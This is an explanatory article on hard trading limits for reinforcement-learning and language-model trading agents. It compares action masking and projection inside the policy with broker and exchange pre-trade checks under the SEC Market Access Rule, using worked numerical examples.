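# Hard trading limits inside a learned policy and at broker and exchange gateways

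## How an agent's order reaches the exchange, and where it can be stopped

A trading agent is a program that reads market data and decides for itself what to buy or sell. Some agents learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Others use a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to read prices and news and write out a decision. A fault in either kind can repeat hundreds of times before anyone notices. The firms that run these agents, and the brokers and exchanges that handle their orders, therefore set hard limits, which software enforces on every order.

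A hard limit can act before or after the agent generates an order. An in-policy limit acts within the policy, the learned function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, and prevents the agent from generating a forbidden order. With an external limit, the trading firm, its broker or the exchange inspects the finished order and refuses it if it breaks the limit.

In this example, which uses illustrative figures throughout, an agent trades one stock, currently at $50. At each step the agent may hold, or it may buy or sell either 100 or 1,000 shares. Four limits apply to it.

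| Limit | Who enforces it | Figure | What it means at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The agent's own policy | 2,000 shares | $100,000 of stock |
| Size of a single order | The broker | 1,500 shares | $75,000 of stock |
| Exposure, including open orders | The broker | $125,000 | 2,500 shares |
| Price band | The exchange | $47.50 to $52.50 | 5% either side of the price |

The share price determines which limit the agent reaches first. At $50, the agent reaches its own cap of 2,000 shares well before the broker's $125,000 exposure limit. If the price rose above $62.50 over the following months, 2,000 shares would be worth more than $125,000, and the agent would reach the broker's limit first. The agent's largest order is 1,000 shares, so the cap on single orders normally has no effect. It guards against software errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns an order for 1,000 shares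 into one for 10,000.

### The policy chooses an action

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. An agent keeps an internal state, which summarizes what it has observed so far, and passes that state to its policy. The policy returns an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. For the example agent, an observation might consist of recent prices, the number of shares it holds, and its cash. Its environment is the market plus everything between the agent and the market, including the broker's checks.

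Many policies are partly random. They give each action a probability, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. When the agent owns 1,000 shares, the example policy might give 45% to holding, 30% to buying 1,000 more, 15% to buying 100, and the remaining 10% to the two sell actions combined. The randomness is useful because an agent that always picks the same action may never discover a better one (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*).

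After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the immediate result. A natural choice for a trader is the change in the value of its account, after costs. The agent's objective, in Murphy's formulation, is the expected sum of rewards over the whole run from a starting state s₀:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last step, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The sum matters because a purchase costs money now and pays off, if at all, many steps later. Developers often multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a dollar earned 100 steps from now counts as about 37 cents.

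Training adjusts the policy to raise this total by making the actions that tend to lead to higher totals more probable. It uses no list of correct trades. As Bista stresses, the agent receives only a score after it has acted, and its own actions determine which situations it learns from. For example, an agent that has never held more than 2,000 shares has no experience of holding 3,000.

A language-model trader also has a policy in the sense used here, because it maps observations to actions, even though it may never have trained on trading profits. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the system gathers market observations and past experience, reasons about them to choose a candidate action, and passes that action to an execution module that produces orders under risk constraints.

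### The firm's software writes the order

In addition to an instruction such as "buy 1,000," an order needs a type, usually a price, and a rule for how long it stays open. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the two basic types. A market order trades at the best price available, generally at once, but that price is not guaranteed; part of a 1,000-share order may trade at $3.00 and the rest higher. A limit order trades only at its stated price or better, so it may never trade.

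Someone has to decide which order type the agent's action becomes, and research on trading agents is often vague about this. Of the 80 language-model systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 47 had a description of their execution semantics, meaning how a decision turns into trades. For the other 33, a reader cannot tell what order a "buy" decision would have become at a real broker.

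Suppose the example agent holds 1,000 shares and draws "buy 1,000". The firm's software writes a limit order to buy 1,000 shares at $50. Before sending the order, the firm may run it through its own checker. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a paper from the futures industry trade association FIA, recommends limiting order size and price within the trading application and blocking any order in an instrument that has no size limit. Limits on the firm's position may sit in the same application or in a separate risk system that monitors several strategies. FIA intends these practices for artificial intelligence as much as for older kinds of automated trading.

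### The broker and the exchange check it again

Most investors cannot send an order straight to an exchange. They go through a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers (as a broker) and for its own account (as a dealer). The broker-dealer has market access, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines chiefly as access to trading on an exchange or an alternative trading system through being a member or subscriber. An alternative trading system is a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being registered as an exchange.

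A hedge fund running the example agent would typically send its orders to the exchange under its broker's identifier. Customers' orders could once reach the market this way without passing the broker's controls, which was called "naked" access. The SEC's Market Access Rule has effectively ended this, according to *Market Access*, a page by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The broker must now check each order before it reaches the exchange, and these automated checks make up the broker gateway.

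The rule has no special provisions for learning agents. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the controls cover all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them. "Order" includes any firm indication of willingness to buy or sell, so an automated market maker's quotes count as well. The duty falls on the broker-dealer that has market access. If the fund's broker sends every order through a second broker, which is the exchange member, the rule binds the second broker.

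At the gateway, the example order passes both tests. It is for 1,000 shares, under the cap of 1,500, and together with the 1,000 shares already held it comes to $100,000, under the limit of $125,000. The broker includes open orders in this total because any of them may trade at any time. Suppose the order does not trade at once and the agent, still holding 1,000 shares, tries to buy another 1,000. A check that counted only shares held would allow the second order, but the broker also counts the open one, gets a total of $150,000, and rejects the second order.

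The order may go from the gateway to several kinds of venue. For retail customers, FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025) lists exchanges, alternative trading systems, and wholesalers, which are broker-dealers that often fill orders from their own inventory. The customer's broker may also execute the order itself. An exchange can apply its price band, the last limit in the table, only to orders that arrive there, so the band does not cover an order that a wholesaler fills from inventory.

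The example order goes to an exchange. Its price of $50 is inside the band, so the exchange accepts it and matches it against the cheapest offers to sell. If enough shares are on offer, the agent then holds 2,000, and that number becomes part of its next observation.

### What comes back when someone refuses an order

Brokers and exchanges commonly report on orders in FIX, a shared message standard. The FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* shows what can happen to an order for 10,000 shares. If the receiving side accepts the order, the sender gets a report with the status "New", zero shares executed and 10,000 remaining. Trades of 2,000, 1,000 and 7,000 shares might follow, each with its own report. If the receiving side refuses the order, the status is "Rejected", with zero shares executed and zero remaining, so none of the order is left in the market to trade later.

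Exchanges with their own message formats send similar refusals. *Order Rejected Message Fields*, from the specifications of Cboe, a large US exchange operator, maps Cboe's refusal message onto the FIX one. A refusal can also carry a reason code. The FIX dictionary that the software company OnixS publishes lists "Order exceeds limit" and "Duplicate Order" among the reasons, but also "Broker option", from which the sender learns almost nothing.

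An order that has been acknowledged can still be rejected. Its status can go from "New" to "Rejected", for instance when a broker accepts it and the exchange then turns it down. An agent that observes only prices and its own position also can't distinguish a rejection from other reasons its position hasn't changed since the last step. The agent may have chosen to hold, the broker may have rejected its order, or its limit order at $49 may still be waiting for a seller. In that last case, the order is using up $49,000 of the exposure limit and may trade at any time.

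### Inside the policy or after it

Now suppose the agent holds 2,000 shares, its in-policy cap, and its policy rates a further purchase highly. The cap removes both purchases from the available actions, usually through an action mask that sets their probability to zero. The policy then divides all its probability among holding and the two sales. No purchase order is created, so a gateway has nothing to block and the agent has no refusal to interpret. Because training runs under the same cap, the agent learns only about these three actions when it holds 2,000 shares.

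If the cap is removed but the broker's limits remain, the policy again chooses among five actions. If it draws "buy 1,000", the exposure would reach $150,000, so the gateway rejects the order. The rejection protects the account but does not change the policy, which will draw the same action just as often in the same situation. If it draws "buy 100" instead, the order goes through, because 2,100 shares come to only $105,000. The broker would allow five such purchases, bringing the position to 2,500 shares, and block the sixth. The broker set its limit to protect itself, without regard to the fund's preference for 2,000 shares.

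So a limit inside the policy changes what the agent can choose and learn, while a limit after the policy directly changes only what gets through. A later limit can still affect learning, because the broker's gateway is part of the agent's environment, and an agent that trains with a gateway in place will experience the consequences of refusals. But refusals can affect the policy only through the next observation and the reward, and there is no guarantee that they will. For this reason, Bista separates the proposed action from the executed action, and treats whether learning should use the first, the second or both as an open research question.

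The firm's own order checker belongs on the external side of this line, even though it can be a few lines of code in the same program as the policy, written by the same people. It is external because it acts after the policy has chosen an order, and it can reject that order without changing the probability that the policy will choose it again.

### Why a penalty or an instruction is not a hard limit

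A softer way to keep an agent within bounds is to penalize breaches, though Bista warns that "a safety penalty is not a safety guarantee." Suppose developers subtract $300 from the reward whenever the agent holds more than 2,000 shares, and the policy predicts that the stock will rise 50 cents. Buying 1,000 shares beyond the limit would then earn $500 on average, or $200 after the penalty, so breaking the limit would increase the agent's expected reward. With a $5,000 penalty, a breach would increase the reward only if the expected rise exceeded $5 a share. Breaches would become rare, but they could still happen because the policy's predictions can be wrong, and a policy that acts partly at random will sometimes choose the wrong action.

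With a language model, the equivalent is an instruction, such as a line in its prompt that forbids holding more than 2,000 shares. The model may obey that line a thousand times and still break it later, because the line is only one of many pieces of text that shape its output, along with the news and the account statement. Even a model that applies the cap correctly can exceed it if it misreads its own position.

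A hard limit compares two numbers and acts on the result, so neither an expected profit nor a persuasive news story can override it. But it works properly only if both numbers are right. FIA calls correct configuration essential, wherever a control sits and whoever sets it. If someone types the example agent's cap as 20,000 shares instead of 2,000, the software will enforce 20,000.

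## Limits built into the policy's choice of action

How developers build an in-policy limit depends on what the policy produces. The example agent picks from a list of five actions, so its software can remove the forbidden ones before the policy chooses. If a policy instead produces a number, such as how many shares to buy, the software either scales the number to fit an allowed range or moves it to the nearest allowed value.

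### Striking forbidden actions off the list

A policy that picks from a list usually works in two stages. A neural network reads the observation and gives every action a score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

π(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

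Here l_a is the score of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions b. A masked softmax changes the scores between the two stages, usually by replacing the score of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Raising e to that power gives a result so small that a computer stores it as zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes this method in detail.

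Suppose the example agent holds 1,500 shares. Its cap of 2,000 leaves room for 500 more, so the mask forbids one action, buying 1,000. With illustrative scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Action | Shares held afterwards | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1,500 | 1.0 | 20.3% | 45.5% |
| Buy 100 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 12.3% | 27.6% |
| Buy 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 55.3% | 0% |
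| Sell 100 | 1,400 | 0.0 | 7.5% | 16.7% |
| Sell 1,000 | 500 | −0.5 | 4.5% | 10.2% |

The forbidden action had the highest score. Removing it multiplies the other four probabilities by the same factor, about 2.24, so the network's ranking of them does not change. The agent can still reach its cap by buying 100 shares five times. The software recomputes the mask at every step.

At least one action must always stay unmasked. If the software masked all five, they would all have the same huge negative score, and the softmax would give each a 20% probability. Holding is normally the action left unmasked, because an agent that is within its cap and has no open orders stays within the cap by doing nothing.

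### Why the policy can still learn

The mask is a piece of hand-written code in the middle of a learned system, so it is fair to ask whether the usual training method still applies. Policy gradient methods adjust the network in the direction

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · G_t ]

where J is the expected total reward and G_t is the discounted reward that followed the action at step t. The formula requires that the probabilities change smoothly as the network's parameters change.

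Huang and Ontañón proved that a mask meets this requirement. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, with derivatives of 1 and 0 respectively. The masked probabilities are therefore a differentiable function of the network's parameters, and the formula gives the true gradient for the masked policy, which is the one that trades.

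In the example, suppose the agent draws "buy 100" and G_t is 1. The gradient with respect to the score of "buy 100" is 1 − 0.276 = +0.724. For each of the other allowed actions, the gradient is minus that action's probability: −0.455 for holding, −0.167 for selling 100 and −0.102 for selling 1,000. For "buy 1,000" the gradient is zero. The agent could not have bought 1,000 shares, so this step gives no evidence about whether that trade would have been profitable.

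A programmer can easily get this wrong by drawing the action from the masked probabilities but computing the gradient from the unmasked ones. The gradient for "buy 1,000" would then be −0.553, and training would lower the score of an action the agent could not have taken. The same network supplies the scores when the agent holds no shares, so the error could make it less likely to buy then too. Huang and Ontañón tested this "naive" masking in a simplified strategy game. The effect was slight on the smallest map, where the agent needed 12% of its training steps to solve the task, compared with 9% with correct masking. On the largest map it needed 49% instead of 18%.

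### Masks in trading systems

In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) builds a currency-trading agent that chooses among ten actions. It can hold, open a position in either direction, add to a position in four ways, reduce it, close it, or reverse it. Currency traders typically borrow most of a position's value and put up a deposit, called margin. At every step the software works out which actions are legal from the direction of the current position, the margin still free, and how many times the agent has already added to the position. For instance, the agent cannot close a position it doesn't have or open one with too little free margin.

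This trader learns by Q-learning rather than by policy gradients. Its network estimates, for each action, the total discounted reward that would follow. Most of the time the agent takes the legal action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it takes a random legal one. Training moves each estimate toward a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over the legal actions a′ in s′

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The system uses the mask in both places, when choosing an action and when computing the target.

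The second use matters because an unmasked target can include the value of a forbidden trade. Suppose the example agent holds 1,900 shares, buys 100, earns a reward of $5 and reaches its cap of 2,000. The network now estimates a value of $40 for holding, the best legal action, and $300 for buying another 1,000 shares. Experience has never corrected the $300 estimate, because the agent can never buy when it holds 2,000 shares. With γ at 0.99, the masked target is $5 + 0.99 × $40, or about $45. Without the mask it would be $302. Repeated updates would carry that error back to earlier states, and the agent would learn to buy up to its cap too quickly because of a trade it can never make. If the mask were applied only in the target, the estimates would be sound, but the agent could still choose a forbidden action, most obviously when it acts at random.

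Q-learning agents also learn from stored experience, so Saidd's system stores the mask along with each step. The simulator checks again that each action is allowed before executing it. If an action is forbidden, the simulator substitutes "hold" and records a violation.

Saidd reports a headline return of 57% on the euro against the dollar, but all of the study's results come from the data that the agent trained on. Those data run from 2022 to the start of 2025, and a further year of prices was left unused. The study used a single random seed, and its main experiments varied the reward, the number of actions and the rules for adding to positions but always kept the mask. The results show that the design runs, but they cannot show that it would make money on new prices or how much the mask contributed.

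*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) applies the same principle to a market maker, an agent that continuously posts prices at which it will buy (the bid) and sell (the ask). The agent chooses among six pairs of prices in a simulated order book and may hold at most eight units, long or short. When it is long eight units, the software suppresses the bid, leaving three possible ask prices. The same restriction applies to the learning target. The reward also penalizes inventory, more steeply once the agent passes half its limit, which gives the agent a reason to reduce its position before it reaches the cap.

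Moret and Lillo first trained the agent on balanced order flow and then exposed it to long stretches in which buyers or sellers dominated. It repeatedly reached the eight-unit cap and lost money while holding that position. The cap worked as designed, but it limits only the size of a position, not whether the position is long or short. A second agent, trained on shifting flow and given an estimate of the flow's direction as an input, made money on average.

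### Scaling a continuous order size

When the policy outputs a number, the simplest way to limit the size of its trades is to multiply that number by a fixed maximum. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025), the policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each stock, and the software multiplies it by a maximum share count, which is the starting cash divided by a maximum price. With $100,000 in starting cash and a maximum price of $100, an output of 0.35 buys 350 shares, and no output can buy more than 1,000.

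This limits the size of each order but not the total position. The same is true of the market maker in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which may commit at most M lots at each decision. Its inventory can change by up to M lots in one step and up to ten times that in ten steps. To cap the position, the scale has to change with the position.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that squeezes the full range of actions into the range currently allowed:

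ã = (a − A_min) × (S_max − S_min) / (A_max − A_min) + S_min

A_min and A_max are the ends of the full range, S_min and S_max are the ends of the allowed range, a is the network's output, and ã is the action the agent takes. Suppose the example agent could order anything from a sale of 1,000 shares to a purchase of 1,000. When it holds 1,500 shares, the allowed range runs from −1,000 to +500. The formula then converts an output of zero, which normally means "hold," to −250, so the agent sells 250 shares.

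Krasowski and colleagues avoid this shift by requiring both ranges to have the same center. In the example, that shrinks the allowed range to −500 to +500. Zero means "hold" again, but the agent can now sell only 500 shares at a time when it is close to its cap and may most need to sell. They acknowledge that the requirement can make an agent too conservative. For a single stock, an easy fix is to multiply positive outputs by 500/1,000 and keep negative ones unchanged.

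### Projection to the nearest allowed action

Projection leaves an allowed action as it is and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest action that the limits allow:

ã = argmin dist(a, â), taken over all allowed actions â

The function dist measures how far apart two actions are, often as the sum of squared differences. When the action is a single order size, projection clips it to the allowed range. At 1,500 shares, a proposal to buy 800 becomes a purchase of 500, while a proposal to buy 300 is unchanged. The network can still propose a forbidden quantity, but projection corrects it before the firm's software writes an order, so projection counts here as an in-policy limit.

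With several assets, projection takes more work. Suppose a policy's output allocates 60%, 30% and 10% of its money to three stocks, and no stock may exceed 40%. Cutting the first weight to 40% leaves a total of 80%. Scaling all three back up to a total of 100% gives 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, which breaks the cap. The nearest portfolio that stays within the cap and adds up to 100% is 40%, 40% and 20%. In general, the software has to solve a small optimization problem to find it.

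Some researchers make this problem the last layer of the network, so that training takes the correction into account. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) does so for portfolios that must keep at least half their money in five preferred assets. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) compares several such layers on portfolios with a cap on each asset's weight. Some of the rival methods needed an added exact projection at evaluation to keep the weights within the cap.

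Projection also distorts what the agent tries. If the example policy draws order sizes from a bell curve centered on 600 shares with a standard deviation of 300, about 63% of its draws exceed the allowed 500. Projection turns these into purchases of exactly 500, so the agent gets most of its experience at the edge of the allowed range. Clipping can also remove the learning signal. Proposals of 600 and 900 both become 500, so a small change to either proposal doesn't change the order, and a gradient that passes through the clip is zero. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) used a policy that clips each raw portfolio weight to between 0 and 1. With the ordinary gradient, a policy that had moved everything into one asset could never have learned to move out of it, so they computed the gradient as if the clip were absent.

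Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026), in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, apply projection to the output of a trading policy that divides money among nine US sector funds and cash. Each day a language model converts the news into risk scores, which the software uses to compute the worst loss the proposed portfolio could suffer within a range of plausible shocks. If that loss is within the budget, the software leaves the portfolio unchanged. Otherwise a solver looks for the nearest portfolio that meets the loss budget and limits on turnover and volatility. In tests on 2019 to 2023, with data from outside each training period, the policy alone exceeded the loss budget on 4.05% of days. Projection removed every breach, and the annual return fell from 12.7% to 11.7%.

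That zero depends partly on how Zarei and colleagues defined the loss budget. The budget is always at least 3% above the worst-case loss of the portfolio the agent already holds, so keeping that portfolio passes the loss test no matter how bad the news is. The limits are also not quite hard, because the software loosens them in steps if the solver finds no portfolio that satisfies them all. It can go as far as doubling the loss budget before it falls back on a fixed defensive portfolio.

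### How the methods compare

The division into replacement, projection and masking comes from Krasowski and colleagues, who sorted 47 earlier works by how they change the agent's action. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for an allowed one. The substitute may be a random draw from the allowed actions or a fixed fail-safe, and it need not be close to the original. Saidd's simulator uses replacement when it turns a forbidden trade into "hold."

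Krasowski and colleagues also tested the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No agent using one of the three methods broke a safety limit, while unprotected agents continued to do so even after training had settled. Replacement earned the highest average reward. Projection was troublesome because small numerical errors could leave the optimization problem without a solution. Masking was easy to add when agents chose from a list of actions, but the researchers' scaling formula gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Agents using replacement or projection did best when training credited the action the policy had proposed and subtracted a penalty whenever the software corrected it.

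This ranking is a poor basis for choosing a trading method, because the version of replacement in the main comparison drew a random safe action. That does little harm when balancing a pendulum, but a random trade costs the bid-ask spread and may lose more money. The conditions behind the safety guarantee do carry over to trading. The agent must start within its limits, every state it can reach must have at least one safe action, and the software must observe the state correctly.

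A cap on shares can meet these conditions because the number of shares changes only when the agent trades. A dollar cap cannot meet them because a price change alone can cause a breach. If the example agent holds 2,000 shares at $50 under a $100,000 cap, a rise to $51 puts it $2,000 over the cap without any order. The mask can then forbid purchases and allow sales, but it could not have prevented the breach.

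Since the survey, researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing safety rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes the risk of each action from a model of the environment. It can mask risky actions before the agent chooses or replace them afterwards. The user still has to write the model, write the code that translates observations into it, and choose a risk threshold, which the sample code sets at 5%. If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky ones. A trading mask needs a similar rule. If a risk manager cuts the example agent's cap to 1,000 shares while it holds 1,500, the only action that complies at once is selling 1,000. A strict mask would force that sale, while a gentler one would allow any sale.

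*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns part of the action mask. People write the conditions for each action, and the system learns from reports of violations to judge whether those conditions hold in a given state. This greatly reduced violations in the paper's tests but did not eliminate them, so a learned mask of this kind does not give a hard limit.

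### Where in-policy limits break

The mask will be wrong if the software has the wrong position. Suppose the example agent holds 500 shares and buys 1,000. The order trades, but the report arrives late and the software still shows 500. The mask allows another purchase of 1,000, and the agent ends up with 2,500 shares. If the software counted open orders, as the broker does, it would get 1,500 and forbid the second purchase. Counting open orders would not correct a position that is wrong for another reason, such as an unrecorded manual trade.

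Other inputs can fail in the same way, and designers have to choose how the software responds. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) masks stocks that have hit their exchange's daily price limit. If the official limit prices are missing, it treats any move of more than 9.8% as a hit, which works for stocks with a 10% limit but misjudges stocks with a different limit. Zarei and colleagues' system treats a badly formatted answer from the language model as neutral news, even if the actual news was alarming. If the position feed is missing, the strictest fallback is to allow only "hold," but then the agent cannot sell in a falling market.

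Delay can cause breaches even when the data are correct. Yıldız and colleagues use investment rules that depend on whether a statistical model labels the market as bull, bear or crisis. The label lags at turning points, and they attribute roughly a third of their policy's breaches in crisis periods to that lag.

A mask also enforces only the rules written into it. Huang and Ontañón's mask covered two of the eight components of an action, so their agent could still choose invalid values for the others. The example agent's mask covers only its position, so the agent could buy 100 shares and sell them again thousands of times a day, paying the spread each time, without its position ever coming near 2,000.

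The mask is often separate code from the network, so a developer who moves the trained network into production can also leave the mask behind. At 1,500 shares, the example policy would then choose "buy 1,000" with a probability of 55%. Training never corrected the score for that action at 1,500 shares, because its gradient there was always zero. Huang and Ontañón's experiments with the mask removed, described in a later section, confirm that this problem occurs. A mismatch between the network and the mask can cause similar damage. If the network lists purchases before sales and the production mask assumes the opposite order, the mask blocks a sale and lets the forbidden purchase through.

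Yıldız and colleagues write that when a layer corrects the policy's actions, the guarantee belongs to that layer and "leaves with it." They instead trained a portfolio policy to follow its investment rules without such a layer, but it still broke them on 4.8% of test days. A simple formula that moved an equal-weight portfolio into the allowed range broke none and had a better risk-adjusted return than any of the policies trained to comply. Yıldız and colleagues themselves consider a run-time check non-negotiable in production.

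The last weakness is that a mask can apply only limits that its software has the information to compute, even if the code and data are perfect. Some limits cover several accounts. Suppose the fund runs two copies of the example agent through the same broker, each with a cap of 2,000 shares. Both masks can work correctly while the fund builds up 4,000 shares worth $200,000, exceeding the broker's limit of $125,000. Saidd's trader has the same weakness because each copy handles one currency pair and has no information about the margin that positions in other pairs would use.

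The fund could divide the broker's limit in advance and give each agent $62,500, or 1,250 shares at $50. This is simple, but one agent may use up its allowance while the other still has some left. Both masks could instead read the remaining amount from a central record, but if they read it at the same moment, they may both allow orders that use the same remaining amount. Neither arrangement covers an account that the fund's software cannot read, such as one that an outside manager trades for the fund through the same broker. The broker can add that account's orders to the agents' orders because they all pass through its gateway.

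## The broker's checks under the Market Access Rule

A broker can add up a customer's orders only if it checks them before they reach the market. Before 2011, some brokers ran no such checks. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, requires these checks and specifies which ones a broker must run.

### The orders that nobody checked

Brokers let customers trade under their identifiers in two ways. With direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange. With sponsored access, orders bypass those systems and reach the exchange directly or through an outside technology provider. Some brokers applied no pre-trade checks to sponsored orders, which was the unfiltered or "naked" access mentioned earlier. These brokers were legally responsible for every trade under their identifiers, but they might not know what a customer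 was doing and had no way to stop it. Some took the customer's word that it had its own controls.

When the SEC (2010) adopted the rule, the fastest algorithms could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm repeatedly ordering 300 shares at $20, at 1,000 orders a second, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

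The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported its goal, but some wanted it to cover only unfiltered access, arguing that ordinary brokerage and a broker's own trading were less risky. The SEC disagreed because a computer fault or a typing error can happen under any arrangement. Others wanted exchanges to run some of the checks because, they said, an exchange could treat all its incoming orders alike. The SEC left the responsibility with brokers, but exchanges could still add their own checks.

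The comments led the SEC to make one change, requiring a broker-dealer that operates an alternative trading system to check orders from funds that subscribe to it directly. Under the proposal, a fund could have sent those orders without any broker's checks. Brokers had until July 14, 2011 to comply, and the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) extended the deadline for certain requirements.

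### What the gateway checks

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for their purpose but gives no dollar figures, so a broker for retail customers and a broker for high-speed traders can set very different limits. It does specify which checks the broker must run, beginning with total exposure.

The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and it must reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, it also sets narrower thresholds, for example for one industry or one stock. Suppose a fault makes the example agent keep sending orders to buy 100 shares at $50, each worth $5,000. If the agent starts with no shares, the $125,000 limit allows 25 orders and blocks the rest. At 1,000 orders a second, the agent would reach the limit in 25 milliseconds.

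The exposure threshold is much weaker against a loop that repeatedly buys and sells 100 shares if the broker subtracts sales from purchases, because each sale brings the exposure back down. The rule therefore also requires price and size limits, which the broker applies to each order or to all orders over a short period. A cap on shares per second would slow the loop even though the agent's position never exceeds 100 shares.

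Price and size limits also catch typing errors. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Comparing the order's price with the quoted price can reveal the mistake, while an exposure threshold cannot, because both orders total $4,000.

That comparison needs a reliable reference price. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, recommends having a substitute ready. For instance, if the best current bid and offer are missing, the software can use the price of the last trade or the previous day's closing price.

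The reference price can also drift. Suppose a thinly traded stock starts at $50 and the agent buys 100 shares at a time, each time paying 1% more than the last trade price. A check that allows 3% above the last trade price never stops it, and the tenth purchase costs $55.23 a share. If the check keeps using the original $50, it stops the third order, at $51.52. FINRA recommends a fixed benchmark of this kind when a broker splits one large order into smaller ones. A learning agent may have no large order to split, because its policy decides on each purchase separately, so the broker has to work out which small orders to treat as one.

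Duplicate detection is meant to catch orders that repeat an earlier one by mistake, as when software resends an order because the acknowledgement was slow. Commenters warned the SEC that this check is hard to calibrate. For example, a learning agent's policy may output "buy 100" at five steps in a row, and the broker can't easily tell those five orders from one order sent five times. The SEC replied that brokers have some flexibility and should consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its order history. A broker that knows the agent decides once a minute could allow identical orders a minute apart and still block two that arrive within a fifth of a second.

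The remaining checks enforce regulations. The gateway must block orders in any security that the broker or the customer is not allowed to trade. A broker that isn't qualified to trade options, for example, needs software that rejects options orders. The gateway must also block orders that break any rule that has to be met before the order is entered. These include trading halts, exchange rules on special order types, and the rules on short selling, which is selling shares one does not own. If the example agent holds 500 shares and draws "sell 1,000", the sale would leave it 500 shares short. A short sale generally needs the right label and a source of shares to borrow, and the gateway has to check both before sending the order.

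One of these pre-entry checks, which covers intermarket sweep orders, may soon disappear. A trader may use such an order to trade at once on one exchange if it also sends orders to any exchange showing a better price. These orders exist because Rule 611 generally stops an exchange from ignoring better prices elsewhere. In June the SEC voted unanimously to propose repealing these requirements (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). The proposal would also delete the definition of an intermarket sweep order and adjust the Market Access Rule to match (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation*). In October a senior SEC official expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*).

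Besides checking orders, the broker must restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of every trade.

### Three orders at the gateway

Suppose the example agent holds no shares and the broker adds three illustrative limits to those in the first table. The broker rejects orders priced more than 3% from the current quote, orders totaling more than 3,000 shares in one second, and any order identical to one it received less than half a second earlier.

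The agent draws "buy 1,000", and the firm's software sends an order at $50. The acknowledgement is slow, so the software sends the same order again 0.2 seconds later. A minute later, the agent holds the first 1,000 shares and draws "buy 100", but the software misplaces a decimal point and prices the order at $500.

| Check | Buy 1,000 at $50 | The same order again | Buy 100 at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
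| Exposure, at most $125,000 | $50,000: passes | $100,000: passes | $100,000: passes |
| Order size, at most 1,500 shares | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Price, within 3% of the quote | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| At most 3,000 shares in one second | 1,000: passes | 2,000: passes | 100: passes |
| Not a duplicate | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| Restrictions, halts and other rules | Passes | Passes | Passes |
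| Result | Goes to the exchange | Rejected | Rejected |

The exposure threshold would have let both faulty orders through, and so would the agent's own mask. The policy chose to buy 1,000 shares once and 100 shares once, both within its cap of 2,000. The errors arose after the mask was applied, in the software that turns decisions into orders, so only an external limit could catch them.

The harm the third order could do depends on the market. A limit order to buy at $500 trades against the cheapest offers first, so if there are plenty of sellers near $50, it would cost about $5,000. In a thinly traded stock, the buyer could pay several times the usual price.

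### Why the gateway must refuse the order

In question 16 of its guidance, the SEC staff rejected two ways of handling a bad order without refusing it, because the rule requires the broker to prevent the order from entering the market. In "chase and cancel", the broker sends the order to the exchange and immediately sends a cancellation. The other method is to scramble the order so that the exchange cannot process it.

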